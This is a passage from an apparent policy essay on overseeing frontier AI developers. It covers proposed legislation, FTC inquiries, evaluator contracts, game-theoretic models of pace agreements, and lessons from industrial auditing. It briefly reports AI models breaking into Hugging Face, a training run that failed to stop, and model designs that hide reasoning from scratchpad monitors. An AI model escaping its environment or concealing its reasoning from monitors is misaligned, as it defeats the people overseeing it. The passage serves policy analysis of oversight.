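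The bill would help less with ordinary faults. At Calder, the invented developer whose monitoring missed 8% of staff requests, nothing had escaped, so the gap would probably not count as a critical safety incident. But if the annual audit found the gap, Calder's managers could no longer keep it private, because the report would go to the Under Secretary and, with redactions, to the public.

The verification organisations would also have to make a judgement that Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make. The bill defines an acceptable level of risk reduction as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing faster development of new medicines against a small chance of mass death is a political decision, and the definition could leave much of it to a private firm unless the Under Secretary's rules are precise.

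The July version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, targeting the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, had objected to an earlier draft because it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Industry groups reply that companies need one national standard. Cost estimates support them, but the best-known one, $600 billion in federal savings through 2035, rests on a trade group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

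On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline that would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", which could be hard to judge when one law has stricter audits and another has faster reporting. Lau and colleagues note that the revision would also require audits of recursive self-improvement. This would bring public authority closer to the question of the pace of development, which developers cannot safely settle among themselves. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

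Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A law may also need to give whistleblowers a way to report violations, which the July bill did not do, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* from the advocacy group ARI.

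### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC already has authority over unfair or deceptive business conduct, so it could act without a new law. Its inquiry became public on September 30, the day after the accord. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

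The inquiry strengthens hierarchy by making false assurances legally risky. If a developer tells customers that it monitors its models closely and its records show otherwise, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. That risk brings a safety promise closer to a credible commitment. But it applies only to what a company says, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

The effect on outside evaluators is less clear. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that METR is also part of the inquiry. Regulators could learn much from an evaluator that has worked inside both companies, but developers may share less with evaluators if they expect the government to collect the evaluators' notes. The FTC has not accused anyone of breaking the law, and Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026) reported in early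 November that the agency had given no date for the testimony.

Trump's AI task force has also told all AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. This gives the government information it lacked in the summer, but Congress has set no penalty for companies that fail to report.

### The federal plan on the FINRA model

In July 2026 the administration considered a plan to give the developers' network government backing. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent regulator for AI, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission as FINRA does. The plan would have given AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting safety standards. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, which resembled the one Hassabis had published days earlier.

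The planned Standards Authority cannot stop a developer from escaping a ruling by resigning. Federal supervision would have prevented this if developers had been required to pass the body's tests before deployment, as Hassabis proposed.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the regulator's design matters more than the FINRA label. It proposes splitting the work between separately funded bodies. No AI company's money would influence the definition of "safe" or "tested", but companies could pay for testing equipment shared by all evaluators. Developers could then contribute resources and technical knowledge without controlling the standard they have to meet.

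### Slow, short of experts and open to capture

The European inquiry shows how slowly public bodies can move. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The Commission asked for information in October, received the last replies on November 24 and may not open proceedings until January. In the meantime, OpenAI paused twice and built a system for stopping research jobs. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission's job is to deter future failures rather than repair past ones. But if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, writing the basic rules alone could take up to 180 days.

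Governments can act quickly when they use powers designed for other purposes. In June, American export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the measures excessive. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because the government had no settled procedure for such decisions. Claims Journal reports that the companies' complaints helped prompt the July plan.

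Expertise is a harder problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and most of them now work in the private sector. Hadfield notes that the only people who might know the answers to some questions about the risks are bound to secrecy inside AI companies. This is a strong argument for licensing private regulators, which can pay higher salaries than public agencies. But the agencies would still need their own experts, because they must be able to judge the quality of a test to judge the quality of a private regulator.

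Public agencies and licensed private bodies can both be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they oversee. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that even a board with a majority of public members can drift toward industry's priorities as those members acquire conflicts of interest. Politicians can also protect companies directly. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In November, Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had signed the accord.

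Officials can also misuse their power against a company they dislike. Anthropic told prospective investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. The evidence is thin, since the agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. But an evaluator or verification organisation that depends on a government licence would have reason to worry about displeasing the administration as well as its clients.

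The FRONTIER Act partly limits this danger. The Secretary of Commerce would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. Several licensed organisations would also be harder to capture than a single agency, which is one of Ball's reasons for wanting more than one certifier. Congress's auditors would check whether those organisations stayed independent of the industry, but the bill's summary describes no similar check on the office that licenses them.

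## Do the mechanisms strengthen or weaken one another?

Proposals to combine several checks on a developer assume that each check adds to the others, whether or not a government backs them. Organisation scholars have long debated a narrower version of this assumption, asking whether written contracts help or harm relational governance (control through trust, reputation and the expectation of future dealings). If contracts harm it, a more thorough agreement between a developer and an evaluator could lead to a worse audit.

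### What a written agreement does to trust

Written terms may support trust. According to the management scholar Todd Zenger in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, a contract that settles whatever the parties can specify leaves each side less reliant on the other's goodwill, and people extend a little trust more readily than a lot. For example, METR does not have to trust Anthropic to let it publish an unwelcome finding, because Anthropic has given up its veto in writing. METR still has to trust Anthropic's staff to speak frankly.

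Trust can also make a contract work better. Puranam and Vanneste point out in *Trust and Governance* that every clause is ambiguous somewhere. Partners who trust each other use an unclear clause as a starting point for adjusting to events, while partners who don't will search it for an advantage. For example, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty. If OpenAI supplies some logs a week late, Apollo will accept the delay if the two trust each other, but otherwise it will wonder whether the logs contain something OpenAI wants to hide.

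The rival hypothesis is that written terms displace trust, an effect known as crowding out. A partner that insists on elaborate protection shows that it expects the other to cheat, and people who feel distrusted trust less in return. Contracts can also prevent trust from growing, because when an agreement compels good behaviour, the other side credits the agreement and learns little about the partner. Kuwabara describes research in which people trusted one another less once the enforcement was gone. A short pilot carries the same risk. If OpenAI treats Apollo well for four months under strict clauses, Apollo will know that OpenAI honours contracts but not how it would behave without one.

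Deepak Malhotra, who studies negotiation, adds that strict and very detailed contracts leave managers less room to cooperate beyond their obligations, experiment and adjust. Magee's *Doing Away with Lawyers* reports his view that non-binding agreements may suit non-profit organisations better, because partners who keep a promise voluntarily reveal something about their motives. Several evaluators are non-profits, but this advice suits them badly because they work with companies that have billions of dollars at stake, and a non-binding promise would leave them with no remedy if a developer blocked a report.

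Part of the disagreement may come from treating all clauses alike. In *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, Lumineau (2017) separates clauses that control a partner, by setting out rights and obligations, from clauses that coordinate the work, by assigning tasks and arranging how information flows. He argues that the two kinds affect trust differently, so studies that seem to contradict each other may have examined different kinds. OpenAI's rule that Apollo may not publish what staff say without confirmation is mainly a control clause. A clause naming a contact for missing records would be a coordination clause, and seems unlikely to offend anyone.

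### The survey and the meta-analysis

Zenger and Laura Poppo tested the two hypotheses in a 2002 article, *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* They surveyed senior corporate managers about how their companies obtained information services, which a company can provide itself or buy from a supplier. The results favoured complements, with contracts playing a large part in generating trust. Zenger argues that the contract matters at the beginning, before there is a relationship to rely on, even though managers often say they never look at it once the relationship is working.

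A later meta-analysis, *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015), pooled the statistical results of 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. Relationships with more contractual governance also tended to have more trust and stronger shared norms. Contracts, trust and norms jointly improved satisfaction and performance and reduced opportunism. The link between contracts and trust varied with the surrounding institutions, the type and length of the relationship, and how researchers had measured contracts.

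The direction of these results is clear, but a pool that large can detect very weak links. If all 33,051 relationships came from one uniform sample, a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, yet it would explain less than 0.1% of the variation in trust. The finding is therefore good evidence that contracts do not usually reduce trust, but it gives little reason to expect any particular contract to build much trust.

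Contracts do not help every alliance, either. In *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances*, Krishnan, Geyskens and Steenkamp pooled 82 samples covering more than 15,000 alliances. They distinguished uncertainty about the partner's behaviour from uncertainty about the environment, such as a fast-changing technology. Contracts worked best when partners could judge each other's behaviour fairly well and the environment was moderately or highly uncertain. When both kinds of uncertainty were high, contracts made alliances perform worse.

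Frontier AI has an uncertain environment, and an evaluator who sees only what a developer chooses to show it cannot judge the developer's behaviour well. The studies found that contracts did harm when these two conditions were combined. Wider access would let the evaluator observe more and move the relationship toward the conditions in which contracts helped. The studies measured how well alliances served the partners rather than safety, but they suggest that a long contract is a poor substitute for access.

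### What the correlations cannot show

Puranam and Vanneste used a formal model to show that a positive correlation between contracts and trust does not prove that the two support each other. In their model, the correlation can appear even if contracts only damage trust.

Suppose, for illustration, that trust at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 is worth 0, 5, 8 and 9 to a pair of companies, so each extra level adds less than the last. A detailed contract is worth 3 after its costs but lowers trust by one level. A pair at level 1 would lose 5 and gain 3 from a detailed contract, so it signs a simple one and stays at level 1. A pair at level 3 would lose 1 and gain 3, so it signs the detailed contract and drops to level 2. A researcher surveying both pairs would find more trust where the contract was more detailed, even though the detailed contract had reduced trust.

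A negative correlation can also mislead. Suppose each pair of companies wants exactly 10 units of protection. A pair whose trust supplies 4 units will write a contract that supplies 6, and a pair whose trust supplies 7 will write one that supplies 3. Trust and contracts are negatively correlated here, even though neither makes the other less effective.

The findings on performance are harder to dismiss because Cao and Lumineau looked at results as well as which companies use both mechanisms. But successful partners tend to stay together, and over the years they build trust and add contract terms. Companies whose partnerships failed are less likely to answer a survey. A manager who is pleased with a supplier may rate everything about the relationship highly.

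Experimenters can avoid these problems by changing trust and enforcement separately. In one laboratory trading experiment, better enforcement greatly increased the gains from trade when trust was high, and more trust increased them only when participants had good means of enforcing contracts. This result supports complementarity more directly than any survey, though the participants risked far less than a company with a trillion-dollar valuation does.

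The relationship between mechanisms can also change over time. Huber, Fischer and colleagues, in *A Process Model of Complementarity and Substitution of Contractual and Relational Governance*, studied information systems outsourcing and found that contracts and relational governance alternated between complementing and replacing each other. Vague or conflicting goals were among the main triggers. A developer and an evaluator may agree on the aim of an audit until the evaluator finds something embarrassing, so the early months of an arrangement, before any such finding, are weak evidence of how its mechanisms will interact later.

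However, control and trust can support each other for decades. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations*, describe a case study of Magnum Photos, a cooperative owned by its photographers, who worry about misuse of their pictures. Magnum screens newcomers for shared values, defines copyright clearly and limits what members may do on their own. These controls have helped to sustain trust for more than 75 years. Frontier developers could copy the clear rules but not the screening, because a pact on the pace of AI has to include whichever companies are at the frontier, whether or not they share the others' values.

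### How auditing can hold a pace agreement together

Contracts can also help a network without making its members trust one another more. Rivals will keep an agreement to slow down if each expects to lose by breaking it, and an auditor can make cheating less profitable by exposing it sooner. A repeated game with invented payoffs illustrates how large this effect can be.

Suppose several developers agree to limit the pace of their work. A developer earns 6 a period while everyone keeps the agreement. If it secretly breaks the agreement, it earns 10 a period until the others find out. The agreement then collapses for good, and the developer earns 2 a period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a payoff of 1 next period is worth to the developer today. A payoff of 1 the period after is then worth δ². Impatient investors or doubts about the company's survival would lower δ.

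Keeping the agreement is worth

6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ).

If the others discover cheating after one period, cheating is worth

10 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good when 6 ≥ 10 − 8δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. If discovery takes two periods, the cheater collects 10 twice. The condition becomes 6 ≥ 10 − 8δ², so δ² must be at least 0.5 and δ at least about 0.71. Longer delays raise the bar further:

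| Periods before rivals find out | Smallest δ at which the agreement holds | Value of cheating when δ = 0.6 (keeping the agreement is worth 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 22.4 |

A developer with δ = 0.6 would therefore keep the agreement if an auditor exposed cheating after one period but break it if exposure took two, even though its patience, profits and opinion of its rivals are the same in both cases.

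The delay before rivals can react to a breach includes both the auditor's work and any wait for permission to report it. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed ran for eleven weeks, and rivals can react only to what an auditor is allowed to tell them. A clause that lets a developer hold up or redact a report can therefore weaken an agreement between developers, even if it is meant only to protect trade secrets. Letting auditors confirm immediately that a company had broken an agreed limit, without explaining how, would shorten the delay and still protect most secrets.

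Reliability matters as well as speed. If an auditor exposes a breach in any given period with probability *p*, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + *p*). The threshold stays at 0.5 if the auditor is certain to expose the breach, but rises to about 0.67 if the chance is 50%, and the developer with δ = 0.6 no longer meets it.

False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because an honest developer gains less from an agreement that might end by mistake. Suppose that discovery takes one period and that there is a 10% chance in each period of a false report that ends the agreement. With δ = 0.6, keeping the agreement is worth 13.7 instead of 15, which is still more than the 13 from cheating. If the chance is 20%, keeping the agreement is worth 12.7, so the developer gains more by cheating. Rivals should therefore ask for a second check before they abandon an agreement, as long as the check does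 not take another full period.

Control inside each company matters for a similar reason. A chief executive who cannot reliably stop a training run cannot reliably keep a promise to rivals, and the rivals may mistake an accident for cheating. During OpenAI's September incident, staff took about two and a half hours to stop a run that should have stopped by itself. A delay that short would hardly matter to a pact measured in months, but it would matter if a model kept training unnoticed for weeks.

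In the game, a cheater loses its advantage once the others find out. If secret progress instead gave the company a lasting lead worth 6 a period after the agreement collapsed, the company would gain by cheating whatever the value of δ. That is a real possibility if AI systems speed up the work of building their successors, because a lead of a few months could grow. Faster detection would still help by keeping the lead small, but an agreement that relied only on the threat of collapse would be fragile. The frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival behaves dangerously are a milder form of the same threat.

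### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang shows how a chain of command can interfere with auditing and coordination. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on the company's response to the break-in and was trying to win support for a common rule among rival developers.

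Many models write out their reasoning on a scratchpad before they answer. Monitors can read the scratchpad, but newer designs may leave less on it. In August, Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to adopt designs that hide this reasoning from people. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni told the Wall Street Journal, in the account Hindustan Times republished, that he had shared with Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

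On September 1, The Information published a story about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to disappear. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

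Two of the three linked their dismissals to outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying he was told that he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and Korbak gave a similar account. Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox.

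OpenAI denies punishing anyone for talking to evaluators. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

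Before the researchers went public, an OpenAI research leader wrote to staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their parting letter. The letter recommended honouring the promise of embedded evaluators, keeping models monitorable and supporting open dialogue with outside safety researchers.

If OpenAI's account is complete, the dismissals may help outside auditing in one respect. A developer that can't stop its staff from passing on more than it agreed to share won't give evaluators confidential material, and would probably let in fewer outsiders. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished the contacts evaluators most need. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear he describes would be reasonable whichever account is true.

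The search of the phones may have added to the distrust. One study that Lumineau and colleagues discuss found that workplace surveillance and employees' efforts to conceal things can turn suspicion into distrust, even if they seem harmless at first. An investigator might see disappearing messages as evasion, while an engineer might see them as ordinary security, which Korbak says they are throughout Silicon Valley.

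Written rules could help here, as the more hopeful hypothesis about contracts predicts. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. A short rule on which topics, people and messaging apps are acceptable would protect the company's secrets and let engineers know which conversations are safe. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo goes some way toward this by listing the employees Apollo may speak to, although a list that is too short would still keep the employees left off it from speaking.

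Rules do not prove good faith, however. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's requests whether or not it meant to honour them, and that only a signal that required it to give something up would reassure staff. He accepts that legal and ethical reasons may keep the company from explaining itself publicly. It could instead let an independent person read the investigation file and report whether it had applied its policies evenly. Employees might find this credible because OpenAI would be giving up some control over the story.

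### Evaluators who need the access

Caring about the future keeps developers honest in the pace game, but it can make evaluators reluctant to criticize them. An evaluator that hopes to work inside a developer for years has more to lose from a harsh report than one that will leave next month. METR and Redwood have acknowledged that fear of deterring developers influenced how they wrote up the Hugging Face investigation.

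The two effects can undo each other. Suppose an auditor would notice every breach of a pace agreement but words half its reports so gently that rivals miss the point. The chance that a breach is exposed in any period falls to 50%, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. The developer with δ = 0.6, which would have kept the agreement under a blunt auditor, now breaks it. This can happen without anyone lying, and even if the contract leaves the auditor free to publish.

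Evaluators also have reason to be blunt, because their opinion is valuable only while outsiders believe it. A mild report on a developer that later caused a disaster would damage their credibility. But that harm is distant and uncertain, whereas a developer can withdraw its cooperation within days.

Contracts can reduce an evaluator's dependence on a developer by making it easier to leave. Zenger, who studied a related problem with Sergio Lazzarini and Gary Miller, partly through laboratory experiments, argues that people who rely on trust alone find it hard to leave old partners for better ones, while a contract makes leaving less painful and new relationships less risky. If all developers used similar terms, an evaluator that lost its place at one could start at another without months of negotiation, and would have less reason to soften its criticism. It would still lose the benefit of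 what it had learned about the first developer's systems, so some dependence would remain.

### Outside approval and inside vigilance

A second check can make people careless about the first. An in-house safety team that knows METR will review its work may leave the tedious cases to METR, and executives may treat a favourable outside report as a reason to cut the team's budget. Trust encourages this carelessness. Lumineau lists overconfidence, neglected due diligence and weaker monitoring of the environment among the drawbacks of trust, and he considers some distrust useful because it keeps people alert and sceptical.

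If an internal safety team relaxes because an outside auditor also checks for faults, the loss can cancel the benefit of the audit. Suppose that the team catches 80% of serious faults and that the auditor, working independently, catches 50%. Together they catch 90%, because only a tenth of the faults get past both. If the team's own rate falls to 60%, the two together catch 80%, the same as the team originally caught alone. If the team's rate falls below 60%, the certified developer is less safe than it was before it hired the auditor.

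Outside checks can also make internal teams more careful instead of less, as Bradach found in restaurant chains that used company-owned and franchised outlets to set standards for each other. The effect probably depends on what the auditor reports. A general approval makes it easy for people to relax, but a report that lists the faults each side caught and the ones the internal team missed lets the board see carelessness.

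If the internal team has to record its conclusions before it sees the auditor's, it cannot rely on them, and the auditor can compare the two sets. The auditor should also keep some of its tests secret, since a team that knows which areas outsiders will examine can neglect the rest. Both measures make the relationship a little less friendly, so a developer that wants its staff to treat evaluators as colleagues may resist them.

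## Evidence from other industries on paid auditors and self-policing rivals

Frontier developers have had embedded evaluators only since October 2026, which is too short a time to show whether evaluators soften their findings to keep their access. Developers' attempts to police one another are even newer. Factories, nuclear plants, chemical companies and stockbrokers have decades of experience with paid auditors or with rivals policing one another, and researchers have measured some of the results.

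### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The court that ordered the scheme expected collusion, so it barred audit firms from working for one plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

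Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had achieved little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of doing one properly, so some auditors were probably reporting figures they had never measured. The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed four things:

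1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

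The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers back-checked a sample of them near the end. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% of them above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without looking too good. Across all the pollutants, auditors wrongly reported compliance in 29% of readings.

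The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Part of that gap comes from a few very dirty plants in the other group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, because honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely to follow. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

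The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show the effect of central payment alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay without back-checks would have helped much, because auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it to the plants. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

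These results bear on Anthropic's hope that pooled or government money will eventually pay its embedded evaluators. A pool takes the fee out of the developer's control, but a developer that still chooses its evaluator can choose a lenient one. METR takes no fee but still depends on the developer for access. Random assignment would address both problems, though Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's affairs.

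Back-checks would need to be more frequent in AI than in Gujarat, where an audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had a separate 20% chance of a back-check, a team with 15 plants would have a 96% chance of at least one, while an evaluator with three developers as clients would have only a 49% chance. Tests are easier to repeat in AI in one respect, because a developer can save a copy of a model and give a second evaluator exactly what the first one tested. But a second test cannot settle a matter of judgement, such as whether staff feel free to raise concerns.

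Credit ratings are closer to that kind of judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This difference supports the worry about Accenture's wider business with Anthropic.

### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

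American aviation went further than Gujarat by letting manufacturers' own employees do some of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises private engineers, including Boeing staff, to approve technical data on its behalf. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling praised this as a good example of government and industry sharing experts.

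Boeing had a strong reason to care about safety because only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in that decade to four or five by 1991, even though airlines were flying at least ten times as much.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that delegating FAA work to Boeing employees created conflicts of interest, and that some of these employees had failed to pass important information to the FAA. It also described heavy pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus model.

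Aviation safety improved for decades under delegation, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. But it left the FAA dependent on people whose careers were at Boeing, at a time when bad news could cost the company a lot of money. An engineer who displeased Boeing could lose their job, whereas a Gujarat auditor who lost one client would still have had others. The internal teams that the White House accord asks developers to form are in the same position as the engineers. They also lack an equivalent of FAA certification, because no American agency has to certify a model before its release.

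In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Bear Stearns and others misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

### How nuclear utilities police one another

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 turned much of the public against nuclear power. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how the industry then transformed its safety standards, partly through surprisingly successful self-regulation. Each company's future depended on the others, because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Within nine months of the meltdown, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

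Utilities fund INPO through dues, and their executives sit on its board. The oil spill commission, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling, reported that a team of about 20 people examined each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The work took five to six weeks. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

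INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives once a year and reveals every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose site gets a 4 must explain it to the others at the meeting, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. Weak sites often get help as well as criticism, and utilities may lend them staff.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities have a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. Their mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums and charges less to cover the best sites. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might lose its cover. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the institute could suspend an unresponsive member but had never needed to.

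The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular sites. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting safety failures at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers had been sleeping on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response, and its concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. According to the commission, INPO had "a great deal of clout" in the industry from then on.

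INPO does not publish its grades, but its experience suggests that confidential findings can work if they reach people who can act on them, in this case rival executives, an insurer and a regulator. Campaigners for outside evaluation of AI have fought hard for the right to publish findings, and they have good reason to at developers where no insurer or regulator backs the evaluator.

Federal law gives each nuclear utility a direct financial interest in its rivals' safety. If an accident costs more than the $500 million of insurance covering the site, every reactor owner in the country contributes. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $158 million for each of 95 reactors, for a total of about $15.5 billion including the insurance. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. If that money ran out,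 Congress would have to consider further relief, as NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* explains, so the public still carries part of the risk.

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant ran at 63% of capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, INPO reported, the median plant ran at above 91%, most plants had no such shutdowns, and radiation doses and industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. These figures come from INPO itself, and every American nuclear utility had joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times criticised INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether industry funding compromises it.

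Safety also saved nuclear operators money, which probably made INPO's work easier. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. By contrast, an AI company that leaves some of its models unmonitored loses no revenue until something goes wrong.

INPO's influence over the industry now looks less secure. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Several others said they might join later, including Oklo, which has backing from OpenAI's Sam Altman. The NRC's chairman has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But self-policing may work partly because of the regulator's oversight, so reducing inspections could weaken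 it.

### Responsible Care and the absence of sanctions

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of American chemical companies fell sharply. In 1989 the industry's main American association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the Responsible Care programme compulsory for its members. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observed that such codes appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

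*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes how little the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme demanded of its members. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A member could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outside check was required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but, when King and Lenox wrote, had never done so for failing to meet the requirements.

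King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked, using federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. The slower rate was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the firmer conclusion is that the programme had no visible benefit.

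Over the same decade, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so comparing only members' emissions before and after 1989 might have made the programme look like a success. INPO's before-and-after figures warrant some caution for the same reason, although its stronger inspections make it more likely that INPO caused some of the improvement.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways self-regulation can go wrong. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join to share the good name of the others, moral hazard when companies reduce their effort once membership protects them, and free riding when companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems in Responsible Care.

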